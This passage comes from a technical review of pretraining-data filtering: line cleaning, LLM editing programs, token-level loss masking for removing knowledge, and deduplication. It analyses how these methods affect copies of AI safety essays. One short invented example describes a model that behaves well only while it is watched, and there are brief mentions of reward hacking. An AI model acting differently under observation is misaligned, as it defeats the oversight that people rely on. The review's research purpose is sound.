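Menus and other navigation make up only 1% because FineWeb's extraction and filtering had already removed most of them. References and citations are the second-largest category of junk, so removing junk lines may strip the references from research writing. The model's 50 most frequent labels also included "informal language", "personal opinion" and "technical description", although the manual check may have returned some of those lines to the clean group.

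Two people reviewed the labels on 50 pages. On whether text was clean or not, their agreement with the model averaged 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers could already see the labels, which may have made them more likely to agree.

Henriksson and colleagues then trained DeBERTa-v3, a small model suited to classification, to predict the labels. GPT-4o mini had labelled each line with its neighbours as context, but DeBERTa-v3 classified each line alone. On test lines, it recognised 91% of the clean ones and labelled the rest as junk. After adjusting its probabilities, the researchers used it to score a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb and made two filtered versions. One dropped lines with less than a 50% chance of being clean, which removed 8% of the data. The other required a 90% chance and removed 25%.

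The stricter version must have deleted a lot of good text. GPT-4o mini had labelled only about 14% of lines as junk. If the larger sample has a similar share of junk and the 25% refers to lines, the model would have labelled at least 11 of every 25 deleted lines as clean.

The researchers trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on the original sample and on both filtered versions, five times each. They measured accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday passage. Models trained on either filtered version reached the original's best score about 6,000 training steps (32%) sooner and finished higher, at about 31%. The paper reports the gain as "0.1 points", which can't be on a 0-to-1 scale because its chart runs only from 0.24 to 0.31. The real difference is probably around one percentage point.

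With five repeated runs, the improvement is unlikely to be chance. But guessing gives 25% on HellaSwag, and these models scored only slightly higher. Scores on this benchmark would also hardly change if the filter removed citations or technical details. The researchers did not train a model on data with random lines removed, but they plan to make that comparison in later work.

### Models that write editing programs

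Rewriting every page with a large language model would clean up more kinds of junk, but the model would have to produce as much text as it read. In ProX, the method of Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Every Example*, a small model writes only a short list of edits, and ordinary software carries them out. It works in four steps:

1. Llama 3 models label a sample of pages, first deciding which to keep and then writing edits for those.
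2. The researchers train small models, with 0.3 to 1.7 billion parameters, to imitate these decisions.
3. One small model reads each page and outputs either `keep_doc()` or `drop_doc()`.
4. Another reads the surviving pages in chunks. It can delete a range of lines with `remove_lines()`, replace a string with `normalize()`, or leave the chunk alone.

An instruction to delete lines 1 to 40 is the same length no matter how much menu text those lines contain. The edits also leave a record that people can inspect.

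Later teams changed what the editing model can do. *RefineX* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) allows only deletions. It has a large model rewrite each sample page in full, compares the two versions, and trains a small editor on only the deletions. The editor can't introduce false statements because it can't write new text, though a deletion can still change what a passage means. *UltraX* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds an instruction for inserting text, mainly to repair pages where extraction has run lines together.

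All three teams trained models on edited and unedited text and averaged accuracy over the same ten benchmarks. In the first row below, both versions had already passed through ProX's page-level filter.

| Test | Training text | No line editing | ProX | The team's newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | RedPajama-V2 | 43.5% | 44.6% | – |
| Bi and colleagues | RedPajama-V2 | 41.6% | 42.4% | 42.9% |
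| Zhao and colleagues | RedPajama-V2 | 43.09% | 43.47% | 43.98% |
| Zhao and colleagues | FineWeb | 45.08% | 45.05% | 46.14% |

Line editing with ProX helped on RedPajama-V2 in all three tests, but in Zhao and colleagues' test it did not help on FineWeb, which is already cleaner. Each team's own method performed best, as is usual when developers run the comparison.

Zhao and colleagues also tested which kinds of edit account for their gain on FineWeb. Allowing only whole-page decisions gave an average benchmark score of 45.22%. Adding the deletion and insertion of lines gave 45.35%, while adding changes within lines instead gave 44.91%. The full set gave 46.14%. With at most 1,000 questions from most benchmarks, each average has a sampling error of very roughly half a point, so the difference between page decisions and line editing is too small to mean much. The test may also understate the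 value of each part, because the researchers made the partial versions by removing instructions from complete programs, which would leave some edits half finished.

A filter that works on lines can still remove entire pages. On AICC, a noisier dataset, ProX's line deletions left a quarter of all pages empty, and UltraX emptied about an eighth. One page that ProX deleted was a feed of video game news, similar in form to page C. Extraction had put all its headlines, summaries and "Read More" links on a single line, so ProX couldn't remove the junk without removing the news too. UltraX deleted the line and wrote the ten news items back as separate paragraphs. Zhao and colleagues chose this case to show their method's strengths, but the problem affects every line filter, because a line filter can't separate text that extraction has merged.

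### FLUX: more line rules, fewer page rules

The FLUX team aimed to delete bad lines rather than whole pages wherever possible. To test this, they built four versions of their pipeline and trained a 530-million-parameter model on text from each. They counted tokens after deduplication.

| Version | Filters | Tokens left (billions) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL+LID | web address and language only | 42.4 | 41.76% |
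| DocFilter | adds page rules for quality, repetition and bad words | 23.4 | 44.24% |
| LineClean | adds line rules and two more page rules | 21.0 | 44.68% |
| FLUX | adds six line rules, drops the bad-words rule | 27.2 | 45.45% |

FineWeb's rules left 24.5 billion tokens and scored 44.31%, and DCLM's pipeline without its classifier left 24.8 billion and scored 44.40%. The final version of FLUX kept more tokens and scored higher than either, which the paper attributes to filtering lines instead of whole pages.

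The experiment doesn't isolate that change, because LineClean added page rules at the same time as line rules, and its gain of 0.44 points could come from either. The last step added line rules and dropped the bad-words rule, which had removed any page containing a listed word. Adding line rules cannot bring text back, so the 6.2 billion extra tokens must come mainly from dropping the bad-words rule. *FLUX* describes the line rules as serving the same purpose as that rule, but none of the eleven it lists targets bad words. The paper also contradicts itself on whether LineClean still had the bad-words rule, though the increase in tokens makes sense only if it did.

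The FLUX team tested its own pipeline and trained each model only once, so we can't tell how much the scores vary by chance. The result is still good evidence that the bad-words rule discards a lot of text that doesn't lower a model's scores on these benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence for cleaning by line.

#### The 5% rule

After deleting lines, FLUX compares the page's word count before and after:

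share removed = (words before − words after) / words before

If the share is above 5%, FLUX discards the page. The rule is meant to catch pages with too much junk to be worth keeping, but the limit is strict. On 10,000 crawl files, the line rules deleted 1.36 billion tokens. The 5% rule then discarded 6.5 million of the 44.4 million remaining pages. This removed another 2.99 billion tokens, more than twice as many as the line rules did.

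The invented pages show how this happens. Treat tokens as words, and assume the line rules catch all the junk and nothing else.

| Page | Tokens before | Junk deleted | Share removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the original | 2,100 | 100 | 4.8% | keep |
| B, a mirror | 4,000 | 2,000 | 50% | discard |
| C, an aggregator page | 2,000 | 1,600 | 80% | discard |

If line cleaning removed all the junk from page B, only the 2,000 tokens of the essay would be left, and FLUX would then discard the page. It would do so even if the cleaning removed only the menu, which is 15% of the page. A less thorough cleaner that caught only 200 tokens of junk would keep page B at the 5% limit, so the essay would stay, along with 1,800 tokens of menu, comments and links. Even page A is close to the limit, since a page with a 2,000-token essay can lose no more than 105 tokens of junk before FLUX discards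 it.

Junk that extraction removes doesn't count toward the 5%. If Apex had stripped 1,900 of page B's 2,000 junk tokens, the line rules could delete the last 100 and the page would pass, as page A does. Whether FLUX keeps a mirror thus depends mostly on how well the extraction tool handles that site's layout. A rule based on how much text is left, instead of how much is removed, would avoid the problem. Page B would have 2,000 tokens left and page C 400, both far above the 50-word minimum that FLUX applies earlier.

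### What a wrongly deleted line does to a text

A filter that drops a good page by mistake loses all of its text but leaves nothing misleading behind. If it wrongly deletes a line, it loses less text, but nothing marks the deletion, and the model trains on the surrounding lines as though they were consecutive. The following examples are invented, and apply published rules to the kinds of sentence that safety writing often contains.

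Deleting short lines can reverse an argument. An essay might state a view in order to reject it, such as "A system that passes every safety test is safe to deploy," and then reply in a separate paragraph, "That does not follow." C4 deletes lines of fewer than five words, so it would remove the reply and leave an essay that seems to endorse the view. FLUX deletes only lines of fewer than two words, so it would keep this reply but remove a paragraph that consisted of "No."

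C4 removes a line such as "Critics object:" because it is too short and doesn't end in a full stop, so the objection that follows reads as the author's own opinion. The FinerWeb-10BT classifier treats citations as junk, so it can delete the line naming the speaker under a quotation, or the list of references at the end of a post, while keeping the claims they support.

**Equations.** C4 deletes a displayed equation that doesn't end in punctuation, leaving "where β is the penalty" with nothing to refer to. FLUX removes lines that look like navigation because symbols such as ">" or "/" divide them into segments. Read literally, this rule would also remove an inequality such as "U(a) > U(b)". FLUX also removes lines that start with programming keywords, including "let". If this rule ignores case, it would delete "Let π be the policy after training", leaving every later π undefined.

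Small error rates add up over a long argument. Henriksson and colleagues' classifier mislabelled 9% of clean lines in testing. If a filter wrongly deleted good lines at that rate, and the errors were independent, a 20-line argument would come through complete only 15% of the time (0.91 to the power of 20). With an error rate of 2%, the chance would be 67%. However, many arguments can lose a line, such as an example, without their meaning changing.

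Editing models have an advantage here because they read each line in context, but they still do more damage to good pages than to bad ones. Bi and colleagues used an automatic scorer to rate the quality of pages from 1 to 5 before and after editing, and counted how many improved or got worse.

| Original rating | ProX: improved | ProX: got worse | RefineX: improved | RefineX: got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
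| 2 | 17.2% | 1.0% | 42.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 21.5% | 5.5% | 41.2% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 8.3% | 5.6% | 12.7% | 4.9% |

On pages rated 2, RefineX improved about 64 pages for each one it made worse. On pages rated 4, the ratio was less than three to one for RefineX and about three to two for ProX. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in their training runs. They used a classifier to select roughly the best fifth of FineWeb pages. Editing only the other pages with ProX raised the average score from 45.08% to 45.65%, while editing only the best pages lowered it slightly, to 44.95%.

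Line editing therefore offers little benefit and some risk for an essay on a clean page like page A, while page B would benefit much more. A developer could edit only pages with a lot of junk. Li and colleagues similarly exempt mathematics, science and code pages from fixed rules. An essay about AI risk written in ordinary prose might not fall into any of those categories, so it might not be exempt.

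## Filtering single tokens during training

Line filters fail when extraction has put good text and junk on the same line. Token-level filtering avoids this because it keeps or removes each token separately. Rathi and Radford compared token-level with document-level filtering by training language models from scratch on data filtered each way. They removed medical content rather than junk, so their results bear on safety writing only indirectly.

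The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, because the models they could afford to train were too small to show such abilities. They wanted to remove knowledge of medicine and keep knowledge of biology, the most closely related field. Their definition of medicine includes diseases, treatments and human physiology, but excludes psychiatry, public health and pregnancy.

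The two subjects often appear on the same page. In FineWeb-Edu, the training data for the experiment, only about 23% of pages had no medical tokens. The document-level filter discarded 18% of pages, but only half the tokens on those pages were medical. It also left medical passages in the pages it kept.

### Labelling tokens

A token classifier needs labelled examples, and Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder to get them. When a language model processes a token, it represents the token as a long list of numbers that people can't easily interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few active features, chosen from thousands. Many features are active mainly on one topic, such as drug research.

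The labelling had three steps:

1. Rathi and Radford took an existing sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's Gemma 2 9B. One Claude model described each feature and another judged whether the description was medical. After they dropped features with poorly fitting descriptions, 600 medical ones remained.
2. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features were far more active than usual (four standard deviations above average).
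3. They extended the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this until nothing changed.

The last step lets the filter catch a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just the word "catheter".

They then trained a classifier on 8.2 million tokens to reproduce these labels with less compute, as the FineWeb-Edu team did with Llama's scores. The classifier uses two language models with 224 million parameters each. One reads the text forwards and the other backwards, since the words on either side can show whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. A linear formula turns their combined output into a probability that the token is medical.

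On web pages, the token classifier's F1 score was 0.894. The document classifier scored 0.941 on its own task, so token filtering did not have the advantage of a more accurate classifier. By the usual rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token and six to train on it. By that estimate, running the token classifier would add at most 8% to the compute needed to train the largest model in the experiment, which had 1.8 billion parameters, and a far smaller share for a commercial model.

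### Loss masking and removal

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering the flagged tokens. Loss masking leaves them in the text, but the model doesn't learn to predict them. Removal masks the loss too, but also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never processes the original token.

Training lowers a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. With masking, the loss is:

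loss = −(m₁ log p₁ + m₂ log p₂ + … + m_N log p_N) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave token i. The mask mᵢ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. Ordinary training sets every mᵢ to 1.

Take the sentence "She inserted the catheter and drove home", with each word as one token. The probabilities are invented.

| Token | Probability | −log p | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
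| She | 0.10 | 2.30 | 1 |
| inserted | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| catheter | 0.002 | 6.21 | 0 |
| and | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1 |
| drove | 0.02 | 3.91 | 1 |
| home | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 |

Masking lowers the loss from 2.86, the average of all seven values, to 2.13, the average of the four that remain. The loss no longer includes the model's poor prediction of "catheter", so training doesn't improve that prediction.

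The word still affects training because the model uses "catheter" as context when it predicts "and drove home", and training adjusts how the model represents the word for that purpose. Removal prevents this by turning the sentence into "She ▢ ▢ ▢ and drove home", but the text then makes less sense.

### How much medicine and biology the models lost

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. To compare token filtering with document filtering at different strengths, they trained 521-million-parameter models on data from which each filter had removed between 3% and 50% of the tokens. At equal loss on medical articles, the models trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology articles, so token filtering harmed performance on biology less for the same harm to performance on medicine.

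Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models. Rathi and Radford express the effect as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30 times with document filtering and over 7,000 times with token removal. Compute grows roughly with the square of model size when the amount of data grows in proportion, as it did here. The document-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-removal model about as well as one with 22 million.

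The 7,000 figure is less certain than the 30. The main series of unfiltered models covers only about a 900-fold range of compute, so the larger figure seems to come from extending the trend to models smaller than any in the series. The test articles may also favour token filtering, because Rathi and Radford removed unrelated tokens from them with the same labelling method they used to train the filter.

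Tests with actual questions avoid that problem. Models trained with either document or token filtering scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and did not affect scores in other subjects.

The researchers also trained the models to chat and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge their answers to common health questions. Token filtering made correct answers about 10 times rarer according to the paper's main text, or up to 20 times rarer according to a figure caption. Document filtering reduced correct answers less. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The document-filtered model correctly named contaminated food but listed the wrong bacteria.

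A filtered model can still learn medicine later. Rathi and Radford measured how much training on medical text each 1.8-billion-parameter model needed to catch up with the unfiltered one. Loss masking required about twice as much of this training as document filtering, and removal required almost nine times as much. The difference between masking and removal suggests a model learns something from masked words in its context.

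#### A second comparison

*DETER* tests a different way of suppressing knowledge, but its experiments also include document filtering and token removal, again with medicine as the target. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss on correct answers to test questions, compared with no filtering.

| Parameters (millions) | Documents: medicine | Documents: biology | Tokens: medicine | Tokens: biology |
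|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | +1.39 | +0.49 | +2.39 | +0.80 |
| 224 | +1.24 | +0.30 | +2.47 | +0.61 |
| 521 | +1.37 | +0.40 | +2.61 | +0.72 |
| 1,030 | +1.27 | +0.44 | +3.04 | +1.01 |

Token removal damaged both medicine and biology about twice as much as document filtering did. At every size, the ratio of medical damage to biology damage was nearly the same for both filters. These figures show that token filtering can still damage a neighbouring subject a good deal. They are consistent with Rathi and Radford, who compared biology at equal medical loss, because a document filter strict enough to match token removal on medicine might have damaged biology even more.

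The advantage in resisting later training was also smaller. At 1.03 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 2.2 times as much medical text to catch up as the document-filtered model. *DETER* compared against a strong document filter, set to catch 99% of medical documents even though more than half of what it flagged was not medical. Rathi and Radford instead chose thresholds that balanced precision and recall.

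### Refusals and imperfect labels

It might be hard to teach a model to refuse questions about a subject it knows nothing about. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused ordinary questions no more often. The model with loss masking refused new health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

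Rathi and Radford think the models learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is enough for refusing a whole subject but not for finer distinctions. Small filtered models could separate medical text from other text, but were worse than unfiltered ones at separating neurology from infectious disease.

Token filtering depends heavily on good labels. Flipping some of the classifier's decisions at random made filtering much less effective, even when the increase in errors was small. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier by removing more text, but it also makes the model worse at everything else. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when masking started 40% of the way through training.

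The training labels can be fairly crude. Rathi and Radford had Claude label whole sentences or documents, gave every token the label of the text around it, and trained new token classifiers on the result. These filtered only slightly worse than the classifier trained with the sparse autoencoder. In another test, they trained a large classifier on labels from a much smaller and weaker one. The large classifier outperformed the smaller one at classifying tokens but not documents.

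### Choosing tokens by what they teach

Loss masking is older than its use against dangerous knowledge. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, used it to avoid spending training on unhelpful tokens. They first trained a reference model on a small set of high-quality text, and then scored each token in a larger dataset:

excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

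A high value means the reference model predicts the token much better, so the model in training probably has something useful to learn from it. Lin and colleagues trained only on the tokens with the highest values, 60% of the total for their smaller model, and kept the rest as context.

A 1.1-billion-parameter model trained with token filtering on 15 billion tokens from mathematical web pages averaged 38.1% on nine sets of test questions, compared with 21.6% for the same model trained on every token. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 66.2% with filtering and 55.8% without. Part of the gain may come from the reference model's training data, half a billion tokens of selected and synthetic mathematics that the models trained without filtering didn't have.

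This method is closer to junk removal than Rathi and Radford's. A reference model trained on clean essays would be no better at predicting a site's menu than the model in training, so the menu would have a low excess loss and be filtered out. An unusual technical argument might also be filtered out if the reference model had not been trained on anything similar.

Later methods choose tokens differently. The method in *BLADE* (2026) scored 1.15 points higher than Rho-1 on general benchmarks after both had processed 5 billion tokens and kept 60% of them. *ssToken* (2025) and *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) apply token selection to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The second paper's method compares a reference model for harmful text with one for useful text and masks the tokens that look most harmful.

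*Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) protects private data, such as passwords, by masking short spans of text to which a public reference model assigns very low probability. In one pretraining test on code, an attacker was given the first three-quarters of each secret and 128 tries to complete it. The attacker recovered 97% of the secrets without masking and 2% with the strictest masking, even though the secrets stayed in the text as context. The method would mask little boilerplate, because lines like "Home, About, Contact" are highly predictable.

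### From medicine to arguments about AI

Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to text about AI alignment and about how developers test and monitor models, but they didn't try filtering such text. In related work, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed whole documents about weapons of mass destruction in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, and *Alignment Pretraining* removed whole documents that mention AI.

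Medical knowledge is easier to filter than arguments about alignment because so much of it depends on specialised words. A model that never learns to predict "botulism" or the name of the bacterium can hardly state how people catch the disease. An argument about alignment can be made in ordinary words, as in this invented example: "It behaved well whenever we were watching. That is also what we would see if it only cared about being watched." Neither sentence mentions AI, training or risk. A classifier that reads in both directions could still recognise the subject from the rest of the page, and the results with sentence labels suggest that developers could train one without a special set of features. But if the classifier caught only the sentences with obvious vocabulary, the model would still learn to predict the rest of the argument.

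A strict filter would also remove a lot of unrelated text, because words such as "reward", "agent" and "goal" appear in safety writing, economics and ordinary conversation. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) make a similar point about hazardous knowledge, which shares words and concepts with harmless expertise. They keep hazardous sentences in the training data, put a special marker on them, and later train the model to give hazardous answers only when the marker is present. Their models answered about 18% of hazardous questions correctly and kept 93% of the original model's score on MMLU.

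A developer could also choose which tokens to filter by their estimated effect on the model rather than by their subject. *Bergson* (2026) reports a test of this on a model fine-tuned mostly on biosecurity text. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest estimated influence on biosecurity questions raised the model's loss on those questions by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003.

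General behaviour may be harder to trace to particular pieces of text. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes ranking 25,000 fine-tuning documents by their estimated influence on various behaviours. Removing the top 10% worked no better than removing a random 10%, except for refusals. The test removed whole documents, and only from fine-tuning data, so it doesn't rule out better results from token filtering in pretraining. But it is a reason to doubt that a filter that can remove knowledge of a subject would work as well for changing a model's character.

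Loss masking would also leave a model with some understanding of the masked text. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) tested this with toxic Reddit comments. Models trained with the toxic tokens masked got better at recognising toxicity as the amount of these comments rose from 20 million to 320 million tokens, but still produced little toxic text. Comments without toxic language gave no such improvement. By analogy, a model trained on masked safety essays might be able to follow an argument about reward hacking in a prompt while rarely bringing one up. Removing the essays would probably weaken both abilities.

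The filter's target matters just as much for pages that mix an essay with junk. The next table shows how many tokens of each invented page a model would learn to predict, assuming that the filter makes no mistakes and that all the comments on page B are junk unrelated to AI.

| Page | Token filter against junk | Token filter against AI discourse | Document filter against AI discourse |
|---|---|---|---|
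| A, the original | 2,000 | 100 | 0 |
| B, a mirror | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| C, an aggregator page | 400 | 1,600 | 0 |

Token filtering aimed at junk keeps the essay or excerpt on every page, as line cleaning was meant to do. When the filter targets AI discourse instead, it removes the essay and leaves only menus, comments, links and advertisements. Running a quality classifier first wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Page B in the earlier example passed DCLM's classifier only because half of it was a good essay, which the token filter would then remove. To avoid this, a developer could check quality again after token filtering, or drop any page that has lost most of its good text.

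## What happens to mirrors, reposts and aggregator copies

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many copies of AI safety writing survive filtering, so it isn't known whether filters systematically drop them. Given how the filters work, they should remove many copies of writing on any subject and usually leave at least one. A pipeline can still lose some or all of an essay's text if it keeps a cluttered copy that a later filter rejects, or if it deletes a repeated passage everywhere it occurs.

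### Finding near-copies

The simplest kind of deduplication looks for pages with exactly the same text. It misses a copy that differs by one character. In ClimbMix, a training dataset, *CMASS* (2026) found two large groups of pages with the same visible text that exact matching treated as different because of a single whitespace byte. A mirror seldom reproduces a page that precisely, so most pipelines also look for near-copies, often with a method called MinHash. Penedo and colleagues used it for FineWeb as follows:

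1. Split each page into shingles, which are overlapping runs of five words. A page of 2,100 words has 2,096 of them.
2. Turn every shingle into a random-looking number with a hash function, and record the lowest number on the page. Repeat this with 112 different hash functions, so that 112 numbers represent the page.
3. Divide the 112 numbers into 14 groups of 8. Two pages match if all eight numbers agree in at least one group.

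This avoids comparing billions of pages with each other word by word. It works because the lowest numbers reflect the pages' Jaccard similarity:

s = shingles found on both pages / distinct shingles found on either page

Suppose a hash function gives its lowest number to some shingle from the two pages. The pages record the same number only if they share that shingle, which has probability s. All eight numbers in a group therefore agree with probability s^8, and the chance of a match in at least one of the 14 groups is:

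P(match) = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

Hugging Face's *FineWeb* gives 56% for a similarity of 0.70, 77% for 0.75, 92% for 0.80 and 98.8% for 0.85, which agrees with the formula.

If we treat tokens as words, pages A and B in the invented example share 1,996 of 4,096 shingles. Their similarity is 0.49, so they match only 4% of the time even though both contain the whole essay. The next table varies the amount of junk on the mirror and keeps page A's boilerplate at 100 words.

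| Junk on the mirror (words) | Similarity to page A | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.85 | 99% |
| 400 | 0.80 | 92% |
| 570 | 0.75 | 77% |
| 760 | 0.70 | 56% |
| 2,000 (page B) | 0.49 | 4% |

If extraction removed the junk from both pages, they would be identical and the pipeline would keep only one. Junk therefore makes a copy less likely to be removed as a duplicate but more likely to fail a quality classifier. Page C, with its 400-word excerpt, has a similarity of 0.11 to page A, so the two would almost never match.

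Comments, like junk, can keep two copies of a post from matching. A public crawl of LessWrong, the forum where much safety writing first appears, had 45,933 posts in May 2026. They averaged 1,324 words, with about 20 comments of 106 words each. If an average post also appeared on its author's blog without the comments, the two pages would have a similarity of about 0.39 and match less than 1% of the time. A few very long threads inflate the averages. The median post has 577 words and four comments, which gives a similarity of about 0.58 and a 16% chance of a match. Many cross-posts probably survive as separate pages wherever extraction keeps the comments.

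Matching can also remove pages that aren't near-copies of each other. Penedo and colleagues put pages into the same cluster if a chain of matches connects them. If an author revises an essay twice, the first and third versions may have little in common, but only one of the three stays when both match the second. LLM360's *Why legacy bucket unionization breaks LSH MinHash dedup* argues that merging groups of matching pages in this way is the wrong goal. It proposes keeping as many pages as possible, provided no two come from the same group.

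For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues avoid most of this by checking the actual similarity of the pages in each cluster. They also divide the collection into 32 parts and search each part separately to save compute. If the division is random, two near-copies land in the same part 3% of the time. A lone mirror will therefore nearly always survive this step, and up to 32 copies of a widely copied essay could survive.

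### Removing repeated paragraphs

MinHash compares whole pages. DCLM and FLUX instead remove repeated paragraphs with a Bloom filter, a compact record of items already seen. The filter always flags a repeated item, but occasionally flags a new one too. According to *DataComp-LM* (2024), DCLM's paper, the program goes through the pages in order and splits each into paragraphs. It leaves paragraphs of fewer than 13 tokens alone and checks every run of 13 tokens in longer ones against the filter.

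If the filter already contains more than a set share of a paragraph's runs, the program deletes the paragraph. Otherwise it keeps the paragraph and adds the new runs to the filter. At the end of the page, it drops the whole page if too many of the runs across all the paragraphs it checked were repeats. *FLUX* uses a similar procedure, with the paragraph limit set at 80%.

A page can only lose text that appeared on an earlier page, so the result depends on the order in which the program reaches the pages. To see how, assume that:

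- the essay has 20 paragraphs of 100 words, and page C quotes the first four;
- page B has ten comments of 100 words, and all other junk consists of lines too short to check;
- the limit is 80% for both paragraphs and pages;
- DCLM's classifier runs afterwards, with the invented scores used earlier.

| Order | Left after deduplication | Left after the classifier | Essay words left |
|---|---|---|---|
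| A, B, C | page A, and page B without the essay | page A | 2,000 |
| B, A, C | page B | page B | 2,000 |
| C, A, B | page C, page A without its opening, and page B without the essay | page A without its opening | 1,600 |

In the first order, repeats make up only 67% of the text checked on page B. The page loses the essay but keeps its menu, comments and links, and it stays in the dataset until the classifier removes it.

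The second order leaves the whole essay on the cluttered mirror, page B, so the essay survives only if that page passes the classifier. If the classifier gives essay prose lower scores, as in the least favourable of the earlier scenarios, page B narrowly fails and no copy of the essay is left. Page A would have passed, but deduplication has already removed it.

In the last order, the program reaches the aggregator's excerpt (page C) first, so it deletes the same four paragraphs from the original (page A). The classifier then drops page C, and the opening of the essay disappears from the dataset.

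A Bloom filter is also more likely than MinHash to remove aggregator pages, because it compares each page with everything before it. A digest of long excerpts from ten essays isn't a near-copy of any one of them, so MinHash would keep it. A Bloom filter could remove the whole digest if it had already processed the ten essays. Both methods would treat a summary in new words as new text, because it shares hardly any long runs of words with the original.

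*DataComp-LM* reports a test on 76 billion tokens in which the Bloom filter removed 26% of the text and raised a small model's average benchmark score from 24.7 to 26.8. Exact matching, MinHash and the removal of repeated passages together gave the same score but removed 41% of the text. MinHash alone gave 25.6, though some of these differences are within the noise. These tests did not measure whether the surviving essays were still complete.

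#### Deleting every occurrence

Olmo 3's last deduplication step can remove a passage from every page that contains it. Ettinger and colleagues divide the remaining pages into 56 parts and, within each part, find every string of at least 500 bytes (roughly 80 English words) that occurs more than once. They delete all the occurrences, including the first.

This follows advice from the developers of the underlying method, quoted in *Suffix Array*, the documentation of a deduplication tool. They recommend removing all repeated sequences. They admit that this breaks the flow of the text. In their example, a sentence about Alice going to the store becomes "Alice wantedstore". In their experience, this doesn't harm the model because the method removes relatively little.

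If pages A and B land in the same part, both lose the essay and keep their boilerplate. A random division puts about 2% of pairs in the same part. An essay with two surviving copies is more likely to disappear entirely than one with ten. Each of ten copies has a 15% chance of sharing a part with another, but all ten are very unlikely to do so. An essay with only one copy is safe unless other pages quote it at length.

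Ettinger and colleagues also remove short pieces of unique text between repeated passages if the repeats cover at least 80% of the span. The rule is meant to clean up fragments. But forum users often quote an essay passage by passage and reply to each in a sentence or two, and if the quotations are long enough, the rule would remove the replies too.

### Which copy stays

Pipelines differ in how they choose between matching pages. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a collection of Somali web pages, uses an unusual rule.

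| Dataset | Deduplication step | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | MinHash | one page per cluster, at random |
| *Fine PT-PT Web* | MinHash | one page per cluster, at random |
| Olmo 3 | exact matching | one page, chosen arbitrarily |
| Olmo 3 | MinHash | the most recently crawled page |
| Olmo 3 | repeated passages | no occurrence within the same part |
| DCLM, *FLUX* | Bloom filter | the first occurrence processed |
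| *SomaliWeb v1* | MinHash | the longest page |

None of these rules favours the original or the cleanest copy. Keeping the longest page can mean keeping the one with the most junk. *SomaliWeb v1* requires a similarity of at least 0.80 to treat pages as duplicates, and a mirror of the invented essay could meet that with up to 400 words of junk. The rule would then keep the mirror and remove page A, which has only 100 words of junk.

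Choosing a copy at random can also go wrong when a quality classifier runs later. If a mirror has 400 words of leftover menu at the top and deduplication matches it to page A, FineWeb keeps the mirror half the time. FineWeb-Edu's classifier would then receive 400 words of menu and 112 of the essay, and would probably reject the page. If the classifier ran before deduplication, it would reject the mirror and keep page A. A developer could also score every page in a cluster and keep the best, but this would require running the classifier on many more pages.

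FineWeb reduces this risk by deduplicating each crawl separately. If both pages appear in five crawls, there is only a 3% chance that the random choice is the mirror every time.

Olmo 3's preference for recent pages helps when an author has corrected an essay, because the corrected version stays. But a mirror that outlives the original site will also replace it. When both pages are still online, their crawl dates are largely random.

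Some datasets let users decide what to do with copies. Penedo and colleagues note that RedPajama-V2 contains 84 crawls, neither filtered nor deduplicated, with labels for many filters and for duplicates. When cq asked in *How to obtain duplicates from minhash?* which pages to remove, Together, the company behind the dataset, advised keeping the page whose id matches its cluster's id. *Fine PT-PT Web* keeps one page from each cluster and records the cluster's size, so that users can repeat widely copied pages during training. It caps the weight of very large clusters, which are usually spam or boilerplate. A much-reposted essay could therefore count for more in training than one that was rarely copied.

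### When removing more copies made the data worse

Penedo and colleagues expected more deduplication to improve the data. They first deduplicated all 96 of their crawls together, starting from the newest and removing any page that matched one in a newer crawl. The oldest crawls lost up to 90% of their text, and 4 trillion tokens remained. A model trained on 350 billion of these tokens was hardly better than one trained on data that had not been deduplicated.

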